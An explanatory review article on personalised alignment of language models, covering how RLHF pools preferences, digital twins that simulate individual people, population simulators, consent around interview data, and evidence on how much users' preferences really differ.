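# Personalised alignment: simulating individual people and tailoring AI assistants to their users

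## Two ways to align a language model to one person

Personalised alignment means fitting a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to one person. Alignment more broadly means getting a model to behave as people want. Most work so far has aimed to suit people in general. A developer collects judgements from many raters, pools them and releases one model with one way of behaving. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, November 2026) still described this as the dominant approach.

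Researchers who align language models to individuals have two aims. Some want a model that answers as a given person would, mostly so that social scientists can question the model instead of people. Others want an assistant whose answers suit the person using it. Both groups depart from the pooled model, for reasons that are clearest from how developers build it.

### Training an assistant on comparisons

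A language model is first trained on a huge body of documents to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given everything before it. This training alone does not make it helpful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, when asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, produced three more requests for stories.

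Their remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard one. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a sample of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking yields preference comparisons, which record which of two answers a person preferred. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, the assistant wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant's weights to raise the scores. The contractors preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

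Nobody in this procedure writes down a reward. The contractors only choose, and the scores have to come out of the choices. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It belongs to a family of choice models that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace to older work on how people tell sensory stimuli apart and how they choose between ways of crossing a city:

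P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. A wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 98% if it is higher by 4. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the chooser perceives each answer's reward plus some random error and picks the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

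A split vote can mean that one person wavered between two answers of similar quality, or that two people knew exactly what they wanted and wanted opposite things. That derivation covers only the first case because it models a single person.

### What one shared reward does to people who differ

Suppose an assistant can answer a question concisely or in detail. 70% of users prefer the concise answer by a reward gap of 2, and the other 30% prefer the detailed answer by the same gap. A developer collects comparisons from all of them and fits one reward model.

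| | Share of users | Reward gap in favour of the concise answer | How often they choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who favour the concise answer | 70% | +2 | 88% |
| Users who favour the detailed answer | 30% | −2 | 12% |
| Everyone, pooled | 100% | about 0.63 (fitted) | about 65% |

The pooled rate is 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 12%, or about 65%. Under the formula, that rate corresponds to a gap of about 0.63, which no user has. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person such a reward model describes a "mythical" user. Here, the mythical user mildly prefers the concise answer, while every real user strongly prefers one answer or the other.

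Optimisation then makes the model give the mildly preferred answer almost every time. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but this preserves little variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that if answer A wins a share p of its comparisons with a single rival, the best policy under RLHF gives A with a probability proportional to π_ref(A) × p^(1/β). Here π_ref(A) is the starting model's probability of giving A, and β is the strength of the penalty. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote share to between the 10th and the 100th power. If the starting model favours neither answer, at β = 0.1 an 80/20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%, and the 65% preference for the concise answer in the example becomes about 99.8%. With no penalty,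 the figure is 100%, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "preference collapse". So in practice everyone gets the concise answer, including the 30% who would pick it about one time in eight.

A shared reward that suits most users can still favour the answer that is worse on average. If the 30% who prefer detail do so more strongly, by a gap of 6, they choose the detailed answer nearly every time instead of 88% of the time, and the pooled rate for the concise answer slips only from 65% to 62%. The concise answer still wins, but averaged over all users it is now worse than the detailed one by 0.4 (0.7 × 2 minus 0.3 × 6). Because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends, a choice shows which answer someone prefers but very little about how strongly. Gölz and colleagues proved that this weakness is general. They compare the best average satisfaction that any policy could reach with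 the average that a trained assistant delivers. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices track their real preferences.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case with higher stakes. A company builds a chatbot to help school pupils with college admissions and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer pupils lose information on how they might afford college. The cause is what the paper calls "hidden context", in this case the user's income, which shaped the comparisons but was never an input to the reward model.

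The defence of the shared reward depends on how often disagreement of this kind occurs, compared with ordinary inconsistency in people's choices, and it has some merit. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People with identical tastes would also agree 73% of the time if each of them picked the better answer 84% of the time, so the figure doesn't show whether the contractors had different tastes or just chose inconsistently. In the same study, contractors who had supplied no training data liked the resulting models about as much as those who had. Slocum and colleagues report 37% disagreement between raters in a widely used dataset and note that much of it is probably random noise. Where that is right, pooling the ratings is appropriate because it averages the noise away.

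Reward models seem to handle genuine disagreement worse than the example above suggests. The fitted gap of 0.63 in that example would mark the question as contested, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models give similar score gaps whether raters agreed or disagreed about the answers. This held even when the models were trained on every rater's label rather than only the majority's.

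More variety in the output doesn't solve the problem either. Slocum and colleagues propose a modified training objective that, at one setting, makes an assistant give each answer in proportion to its support. This is an improvement for an assistant that should reflect the range of opinion on, say, income inequality. In the example, though, the assistant would randomly give concise answers 65% of the time and detailed ones 35% of the time. Only 56% of users would get the kind they prefer, compared with 70% if everyone got the concise answer. To do better than 70%, the assistant needs some information about who is asking, for example through a separate reward for each user.

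Users differ in much more than the length of answer they prefer. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who ask what happens after death. One wants the biology of brain death and the other wants the comfort of Christian scripture, so no compromise answer would serve both.

### One person, two models

Simulation means making a model answer or act as a particular person would. Researchers test it by comparing the model's answers with the person's own. Tailoring means making an assistant's answers suit a particular user, and researchers test whether those answers serve the user well. Neither name is standard, and simulation overlaps with what other writers call user modelling or role-playing, while tailoring overlaps with what they call personalisation.

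The tests differ widely, as an invented example shows. Jean Pollard is 61, drives a school bus and has recently had a heart scan. A research team interviewed her last year and gives a language model the transcript. The result is a digital twin, a language model supplied with data about one real person so that it answers as that person. The team asks the twin a survey question about how much confidence it has in doctors, and it answers "only some". The team then asks Jean the same question. If she also answers "only some", the twin passes the test on that question, whether or not her doctors deserve more confidence.

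That evening Jean pastes the clinic's letter into her assistant. The letter gives her "ejection fraction" as 45%, mildly reduced. The assistant has stored that she likes plain words and needs a medical certificate to keep driving. A good answer would explain that the figure is the share of blood that leaves the heart's main chamber with each beat, and that a healthy heart pushes out only about 50 to 70%, so 45% is a little low. It might also suggest that she ask the clinic about the certificate. To judge the answer, one would have to check whether Jean understood the letter and knew what to do next.

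When Jean first read the letter, she mistakenly thought her heart was working at less than half strength. A faithful twin given the same letter would make the same mistake and be scored as correct, but an assistant that made it would have frightened her needlessly.

The formal definitions differ in the same way. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines tailoring by adding the user as a third input to the reward, which in ordinary RLHF depends only on the prompt and the answer. The score r(x, y, u) measures how well answer y to prompt x satisfies user u, and the goal is to find, for each user, the policy with the highest expected score. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) describes simulation as predicting a target user's responses from the dialogue so far and additional data about that user. The user's satisfaction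 is not part of this task. In the best-known example of simulation, summarised in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people in depth and gave a model each person's whole transcript as the basis for answering questions about that person.

Some authors treat the two aims as one. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) defines its subject as matching an individual's preferences while also "mirroring their behavior, thinking, and decision-making". In Jean's case, no single answer about the letter could do both.

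### How the surveys sort the field

Much of the confusion comes from the word "persona", which means a text description of a real or invented person that someone gives to a model. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) observes that researchers use personas both to simulate people and to tailor assistants to them. Knowing that a project uses a persona therefore tells us little about its purpose. For example, "Jean, 61, bus driver, likes plain words" could begin the instructions for a model that simulates Jean or for one that assists her.

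*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the literature into role-playing, where the model acts out a persona, and personalisation, where the persona is the user's and the model takes their needs into account. This rightly separates Jean's twin from Jean's assistant. But most of the role-playing work the survey covers doesn't simulate a particular person. It gives models roles to help them do a task better, as when copies of a model play a chief technology officer, programmers and testers in a software project, doctors in a diagnostic system, or judges in an evaluation scheme.

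In *From Persona to Personalization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead classify personas by how specific they are. Demographic personas represent groups, such as an occupation or a personality type, and draw on statistical stereotypes in the model's training text; "You are a mathematician" is enough to set one up. Character personas represent well-known fictional characters, historical figures or living celebrities. Developers build them from novels, films and biographies, mainly for entertainment and companionship. Developers build individualised personas from specific people's data and update them as the data change. This last class separates the work on individuals from the rest, but it doesn't distinguish digital clones from personal assistants.

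Taking the individualised personas of Chen and colleagues and dividing them by who the persona belongs to, as Tseng and colleagues do, comes close to what is needed. But ownership can mislead. If a model plays a patient old schoolteacher because Jean learns best from one, it has a persona of its own, but this is still tailoring, because the purpose is to serve Jean and the test is whether she learns. Xie and colleagues use purpose to distinguish replicating a user's behaviour from catering to a user's preferences, and criticise earlier surveys, including the one by Tseng and colleagues, for failing to do so. The criticism is a little harsh, since Tseng and colleagues do separate acting a part from serving a user, but purpose is the better criterion.

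By that criterion, a good deal of role-playing research is not about individuals. A model that plays Hermione Granger can be true or false to the books, but there is no real Hermione whose answers researchers could compare with the model's. A model that plays a neurologist succeeds if its diagnosis is right. Demographic personas are the easiest to mistake for simulations of an individual, because their descriptions can look quite specific. "A 61-year-old woman who drives a school bus" fits thousands of people, and a model given that prompt might match their average answer on confidence in doctors and still get one woman's answer wrong.

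## The case for simulating particular people

Surveys and experiments are slow and expensive, and researchers often discover only at the end that they asked the wrong question or tested the wrong message. People who simulate individuals want a cheap way to test questions and messages beforehand. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that academics could run pilot experiments on digital twins to choose which materials to try on real participants, and that firms could screen product ideas the same way. The best-known project of this kind is the work of Joon Sung Park, Michael Bernstein and Robb Willer at Stanford University. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) adds policy-making as a use, as well as sudden shocks whose effects nobody has had time to measure. For instance, a transport authority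 about to close a metro line has to plan before it knows how passengers will react. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) points out that surveys rarely cover the exact group and change in question.

Some of these jobs need only a simulated crowd. One argument for simulating particular people is that researchers can check the simulation by asking the real person the same question. Another is that less detailed descriptions work badly. Park and colleagues report that models prompted with someone's demographics often misjudge the individual, make people's answers too alike and exaggerate the effects of experiments. A simulation based on an interview about someone's whole life can also be reused for questions that nobody had in mind at the time of the interview.

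Simulation also appeals to people who study groups that surveys seldom reach. This is the weakest part of the case for twins, because researchers have to reach a person once before they can simulate them. The Stanford team wanted 10.6% of its participants to have no high-school degree, but only 2.3% did. Park and colleagues also caution that their results don't establish that simulated observations can or should replace human ones.

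Companies are less cautious. Park, Bernstein and their co-author Percy Liang founded Simile, which sells simulations of consumers, and Willer holds equity in it. Another co-author, Jonne Kamphorst, co-founded a competitor, Prior Foundry. The team designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that investors valued Simile at $2 billion in July 2026, and that the pharmacy chain CVS Health had used 400,000 of Simile's twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. CVS's venture arm is also an investor, according to CFi.CN's *AI公司Simile五个月估值达20亿美元* (2026). By Simile's own calculation, its simulations are 85 to 99% accurate.

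Its rival Aaru, worth almost $1 billion, simulates whole populations from public and licensed data. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026) reports that Aaru reran a complex survey by the consultancy EY in one day and closely matched the original results, but got the 2024 US election wrong. The election was the harder test because the result wasn't known yet.

### From groups to invented characters

Researchers first used the method to simulate groups. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the demographic answers of participants in large US surveys into short first-person backstories, one for each participant. Each text stopped where an answer was due, and GPT-3 completed it. One backstory described a young, upper-class white man who was a strong Republican and was about to list four words for typical Democratic Party supporters. GPT-3 continued with "liberal", "socialist",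 "communist" and "atheist".

The researchers call the property they were testing "algorithmic fidelity": how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output match those in real sub-populations. If a model has it, they can correct for the fact that its training text over-represents some groups. They call the correction silicon sampling:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B

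Here V is a vote or another answer, and P(B) comes from a representative survey instead of the model. Suppose 40% of people under 50 and 60% of older people support a candidate, and a model reproduces both figures. If under-50s wrote 80% of its training text, the model on its own would put support at about 44%. With backstories drawn half from each age group, the estimate becomes 50%. The correction works only if the model's estimate for each group is accurate.

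Argyle and colleagues showed 2,873 people four-word lists written by survey participants and by GPT-3, and had them judge whether a human wrote each one. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by humans, a difference easily explained by chance. The researchers state explicitly that simulating groups accurately doesn't imply an ability to simulate a specific individual.

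A backstory is also static, with no events in it and no way to add any. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave simulated characters a past. They invented 25 residents of a small game town, Smallville, described each in a paragraph, and let a version of ChatGPT decide what the characters did. The software kept a log for each character, the memory stream, of everything that the character did or witnessed. The log soon grew too long for a prompt, so the software had to select from it. It scored every memory against the current situation:

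score = recency + importance + relevance

The software multiplies a memory's recency score by 0.995 for every game hour since it last retrieved that memory, so the score drops to 89% after a day and 43% after a week. For importance, the language model rates each new memory from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). Relevance is the similarity between the memory and the current situation, which the software measures by turning both into lists of numbers and comparing their directions. It then rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1 across the memories, adds them up, and puts the memories with the highest totals into the prompt.

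Suppose a user asks one character, Maria, what she might give her acquaintance Wolfgang for his birthday, and her log contains three memories. The scores in this example are invented.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate breakfast, 1 hour ago | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Heard Wolfgang describe the music he composes, 2 days ago | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
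| Got into college, 3 days ago | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The conversation about music comes first, although it is neither the latest memory nor the most important.

Retrieval alone gave shallow answers. When a user asked the student Klaus which acquaintance he would choose to spend an hour with, the software picked the dorm neighbour he ran into most often, though they had barely talked. To fix this, the software also had the model reflect on stored memories. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, about two or three times a day, the software gave the model the latest 100 memories and asked for three general questions that could be answered from them. It retrieved memories for each question, had the model draw conclusions that cited particular memories, and stored the conclusions as new memories that later reflections could build on. With reflections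 in the log, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

The software also planned each character's day, because a model that picked a plausible action for each moment had Klaus eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. It first wrote a plan in five to eight parts, then divided it into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At every time step, the model received what the character could see and chose whether the character should carry on or react. If the character reacted, the software rewrote the rest of the plan.

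For the controlled evaluation, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters about themselves, their memories, their plans, their reactions to surprises and their views of others. Each of 100 raters watched a replay of one character's life and ranked five sets of answers by how believable they were. Four sets came from versions of the software with different amounts of memory switched on, and crowdworkers wrote the fifth in the character's voice. The researchers converted the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which are similar to chess Elo ratings. The full system scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflection, 25.6 without reflection or planning, and 21.2 with no memory at all. The crowdworkers scored 23.0. Under TrueSkill's usual settings, the full system would win about nine in ten comparisons with the version that had no memory. The researchers also describe the gap between these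 two versions as eight standard deviations. This is misleading because those standard deviations measure uncertainty about each rating and shrink as more raters take part.

In a separate two-day run, news of a Valentine's Day party spread from one character to 13, and five of the 12 invited characters attended. Running the town for those two days cost thousands of dollars. The characters were also too agreeable. Isabella, who hosted the party, rarely turned down a suggestion and gradually adopted other characters' interests. Park and colleagues suspect this came from the training that makes chatbots helpful and polite.

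All of this was a test of believability. As with Hermione Granger, there was no real Isabella to compare the answers with.

### Copying a real person

Person-specific twins solved that problem because they were based on people who could answer for themselves. The twins can be built from four main kinds of information. In the table, the survey costs come from Toubia and colleagues and the rest from Park and colleagues.

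| Input | What it contains | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, gender, race, ideology, party | Little: the recruitment panel supplies them |
| Self-written persona | A short paragraph on background and personality | A few minutes of writing |
| Survey answers | 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and more | $37 for about 2.4 hours, including a session that repeats earlier questions |
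| Interview | A life story and views on society, about 6,500 words | $60, which covers an interview of about two hours and the surveys and experiments that came after it |

The Stanford team used software to conduct all 1,052 interviews by voice, a job that used to need trained staff. The software asked each person 99 scripted questions and about 82 follow-ups, which it chose using running notes on the interviewee, much like the reflections in Smallville. If someone said they had enjoyed nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about favourite trails. The script came from the American Voices Project, an existing study of life in the United States, so the team could not shape the interview around the questions it would later use as a test.

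Even with automatic interviewers, the cost grows with every person simulated. According to Dina, Simile's stated goal is to model all eight billion people on earth. At $60 each, payments to interviewees alone would total $480 billion, so most of those twins would have to be based on less detailed data.

Turning the material into a twin is surprisingly simple. The current version of the Stanford study has no memory scores and no planning. A single prompt to Claude Opus 5.5 holds everything, because a recent model can take in the whole transcript at once. For Jean Pollard, the bus driver from the earlier example, the prompt might look like this:

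| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Simulate this specific respondent and answer as she would, relying only on what the materials support |
| Interview | The transcript, in which Jean says that a doctor dismissed her sister's symptoms for a year, but that the heart clinic treated her kindly |
| Survey answers | Her answers to other questions, for example that she has hardly any confidence in Congress |
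| New question | How much confidence does she have in doctors: a great deal, only some, or hardly any? |
| Format | One of the listed options, word for word |

The model returns "only some". One prompt can carry up to four questions, which avoids sending the long transcript again for each one.

The test would be worthless if the prompt already contained Jean's own answer, so the researchers remove the target question from the survey answers. To predict a personality trait, they remove every question about that trait. They also screened all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions for overlap, and dropped 27 survey questions from the test.

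What remains can still help. Sometimes the answer turns up in the transcript under another topic, but more often the model has to infer it. If Jean mentions that the depot manager changed her route, the model can infer that she probably has a supervisor. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answers to about one in ten survey questions and give some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably relies on how people like Jean tend to answer. Interviews and surveys bring the twins' survey answers closer to those of the people they simulate, but they don't do the same for the twins' choices in games played for money.

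Toubia and colleagues built their twins from survey answers alone. They put part of each participant's record in the prompt, held back another part as the test, and used repeated answers to measure how consistent the person is. They tried more than a dozen variations in format, model and instructions, and accuracy hardly changed.

### Training on other people's answers

A prompted twin relies on whatever the model learned about people from its general training. The alternative is to train it on human answers. Developers usually do this with an adapter, a small set of added weights. In the common type, LoRA, a large table of weights W stays fixed and training adjusts only two thin tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

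W + B × A

If W is 8,000 by 8,000, it contains 64 million numbers. If B is 8,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 8,000, training adjusts only 128,000 numbers.

Park and colleagues trained such adapters for Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights. They divided the participants into five groups, trained on the interviews, surveys and answers of four, and predicted the answers of the fifth, repeating this for each group. Jean's own answer about doctors would therefore not be in the training data for the adapter that predicted it. That adapter would have learned from hundreds of other people how what someone says in an interview relates to their confidence in doctors. This method requires hundreds of people to have already answered the same question, so it doesn't help with new questions. Park and colleagues therefore treat the trained models as a benchmark.

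Binz and colleagues (2024) aim for something more general in *Centaur*, which *Nature* published in 2025. Their model, also called Centaur, is an adapter for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. They hope that one model can predict behaviour across all the areas that psychologists study. The critique *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur does remarkably well on its benchmark, but argues that a model trained on such experiments may predict choices without sharing anything with human thinking, so one has to examine the training data before drawing conclusions. That dispute matters less to someone who only wants predictions. For simulating individuals, the main limitation is that Centaur has one set of weights for everybody, so anything specific to Jean still has to come from the prompt.

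### Predicting a crowd is a different task

Suppose 100 bus drivers answer the question about doctors, and 60 choose "only some" while 40 choose "a great deal". A simulator that forecasts a 60/40 split predicts the split perfectly, but doesn't show which answer Jean gave. If it assigns those answers at random to 100 simulated drivers, the split is still correct, but only about 52 of them match the real drivers they simulate. Giving every simulated driver the answer "only some" gets 60 right, but makes the forecast of the split much worse.

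Population simulators go for the split. Imam trained a model on more than 12 million published results for groups in about 40 European countries, such as the answers of women over 65 in one country to one question. The model starts from a reference, normally the national result, and predicts how far the group departs from it. The measure of error is the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |actual share − predicted share|, summed over the answer options

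A forecast's error is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to make the forecast correct. On 278 held-out questions, Imam's model had an average error of 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a conventional statistical model and 5.6% for using the national figure. The gain is small because most groups answer much like their country as a whole. Almost all of these questions also came from survey series that the model had trained on. In a separate test on new questions, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did better than Imam's model.

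Imam also applied the model to a planned metro closure. A standard formula from transport planning predicted that 9.3% of affected riders would change their behaviour. Starting from that figure, the model predicted 11.8%, with a stronger reaction among people under 40. Without the formula, it predicted 45%, which suggests that the 11.8% estimate came mostly from the formula. The closure hasn't happened yet, and Imam has locked the forecast so that it can be scored afterwards. Imam founded Bineric AI, which sells a simulation platform based on the model.

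Other simulators use invented people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, built 500 million synthetic households from survey data and had 12 million of them decide whether to put off a large purchase or borrow for it, under two sets of credit conditions. On real people's answers to financial questions, the decision model was right 74.6% of the time, against 71.8% for always giving the most common answer. This may be good enough to study how spending shifts when credit gets easier, but nobody can check an individual household's answer because the households don't exist.

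### Consent and control of the data

Using synthetic households requires no consent, which Imam presents as an advantage. In Europe, interview records are personal data, and stricter rules apply when they cover health, politics or religion. A model trained on published group results avoids this problem, although its forecasts can still reinforce stereotypes if people read them as facts about individuals.

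The Stanford team spent more than six months working out consent with the university's ethics board. It told participants that it would use their data to build models of how they might behave, and that other academics might get access. It replaced their names with pseudonyms but warned them that full anonymity was hard, since a life story can identify someone even without a name. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the team has promised to honour deletion requests for 25 years.

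Stanford holds all the data. Other researchers can apply for the survey answers, with names removed, but the team hasn't released the interviews or the twins built from them. The consent terms allow only academic use, so Simile can't sell these twins even though its founders created them. Those terms don't cover the twins Simile builds for clients from other data.

Toubia and colleagues, by contrast, put their full dataset online because outsiders could not check twins built on closed data. Anyone can now build and test twins of their 2,058 participants, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Survey answers reveal less than a life story, but these cover depression, anxiety, income, religion and politics.

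Consent to an interview also doesn't settle what others may ask the twin. The Stanford interviewer had instructions not to press anyone who refused a question for privacy reasons. The twin's prompt has no such rule and requires it to choose one of the listed answers. If Jean had declined to talk about her marriage, a researcher could still ask her twin about it and get a guess. The team did warn participants that future models might infer more about them than current models could.

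## The case for fitting assistants to each user, within limits

The case for tailoring assistants to their users starts with who decides how an assistant behaves. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue that a few developers and researchers, with feedback from typically fewer than 100 paid raters, have set the norms for hundreds of millions of users. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". One of their examples is WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that defaulted to Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

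Their alternative is to make the probability of each next word depend on the user, U, as well as on the words so far:

P(next word | words so far, U)

A user in Jaipur who asked about weddings might then get an answer about Hindu ceremonies. If the assistant had only guessed from the location, though, it would be wrong for a Muslim user in the same city. Kirk and colleagues list both the benefit and the risk:

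| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Faster and more useful answers, respect for the user's values, more control, a sense of being understood | The work of giving feedback, dependence, reinforced biases, profiling, attachment to a machine, loss of privacy |
| For society | Access for people whom standard assistants serve badly, wider representation of values, more say in how models behave, higher productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, lost jobs, environmental costs |

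Many of the benefits and risks have the same cause. Jean Pollard's assistant can explain her heart scan well because it has stored the fact that she needs a medical certificate to drive. Anyone who obtained that record would learn that a school bus driver has a heart problem. The effort of giving feedback also weakens the fairness argument, because the people whom the defaults serve worst must correct the most.

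Kirk and colleagues don't estimate how likely or serious these effects are. They also don't claim that a tailored assistant would give people what they would want on reflection.

### Who sets the limits

One proposal sets three tiers of limits, in which no tier can permit what a higher one forbids. The top tier is national and international law, which forbids some content, such as child abuse material or incitement to genocide, for all users. Each developer then adds its own restrictions on content that is legal but harmful or disputed. The user controls whatever is left.

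Suppose a user wants an assistant that answers every political question with an "anti-woke" joke. Such jokes are legal in most democracies, so the request passes the first tier. Kirk and colleagues expect developers to differ at the second tier, where one might allow the jokes and another might permit only centrist positions. If the developer allows them, the user decides the rest, such as how long the jokes are and how simple the language is.

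If the user then wants racist jokes, and these are legal where the user lives, the developer has to decide again whether to allow them. Kirk and colleagues think letting users create a racist model risks serious harm. Jokes that call for genocide are illegal, so the developer has no decision to make about them.

The developer therefore decides most of the contested requests, which is awkward for an argument that began with developers having too much power. Kirk and colleagues suggest that users might have complete control over reading level, style and what the assistant remembers, but users would have a say over values only as far as a company allowed it.

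### How much users differ

Kirk also led the project that produced the best-known evidence on the subject, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the team recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples of about 300 people each from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census. Overall, the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

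Participants first described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave, and scored the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Most then held six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models, told to use no more than 50 words, answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which gave a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which offered two answers to rate at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

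Most participants agreed that an AI should be factual, fluent and helpful, and average importance scores for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about whether an AI should be tailored to reflect their own values. The average importance score for this was 54, and answers varied widely.

Preferences also varied between groups. One model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. These shifts are hard to interpret, because rankings based on random groups of 100 participants also varied a lot. Comparing people who asked essentially the same question gives more convincing evidence. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Across such clusters of matching questions, people's preferences still differed.

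Who chose the model also mattered. In a simulation, 100 Americans picked one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the population as a whole did better than when the group was representative, but non-white Americans did worse.

In the US sample, participants shown the most popular model alongside three others would choose it 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that no single model will satisfy a whole population. But the figure may not reflect only differences in taste, because people with identical tastes would also choose different models if they asked about different things or if each model's answers varied in quality.

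*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) has a similar difficulty. It ranked models separately for 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and found that the overall ranking was wrong for most of them. But the topics users asked about and the way they wrote helped to predict their rankings. A programmer and a poet may prefer different models because one is better at code and the other at verse, in which case a shared assistant that was good at both would suit them both.

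### Taste or noise

Sceptics point out that people also disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%. One participant greeted a model three times, got the same friendly greeting back, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Still, the ratings in the other 80% of pairs were less than 15 points apart, so they aren't mostly noise.

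*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a very small retest in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 59% where their first preference had been slight. Someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time would make the same choice both times in 68% of repeats (0.8² + 0.2²). Even a perfect model of that person would predict only about 80% of their choices.

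That 68% is lower than the 73% agreement Ouyang and colleagues found between different contractors. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it adds to the doubt about whether such disagreement reflects different tastes.

On moral questions, people change their answers less often but still noticeably. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20% of the time, and more often on harder cases. Some changes may reflect further thought and others tiredness. An assistant should follow the first kind and ignore the second, but it can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

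Stable tastes seem to exist, at least for simple features. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM and found that people differed most clearly in how much they favour longer answers. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 0.23 standard deviations higher. The effect had a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, so it was slight (0.06) for someone one standard deviation below the average and substantial (0.40) for someone one above.

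These people are hard to tell apart. Each had about six conversations, and estimates of what a person rewards from two halves of their data were almost unrelated (average correlation 0.02). A standard model of the average participant correctly predicted which of two answers someone rated higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from using a better model of the average participant.

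*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from personalisation even with far more data per user. The study fitted a shared reward plus a personal correction for each of 200 people from another dataset, Community Alignment, who had typically made 225 comparisons each. The corrections didn't improve predictions, even for users with 250 comparisons or more. For invented users with built-in tastes, the same method predicted choices 40 percentage points better with a user's own reward than with someone else's, but for real users the difference was about zero.

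This is the strongest evidence against large individual differences in these datasets. It isn't conclusive, because the method would miss weak tastes and tastes that one particular reward model doesn't represent simply. Eldagla and colleagues say that individual preferences may still exist.

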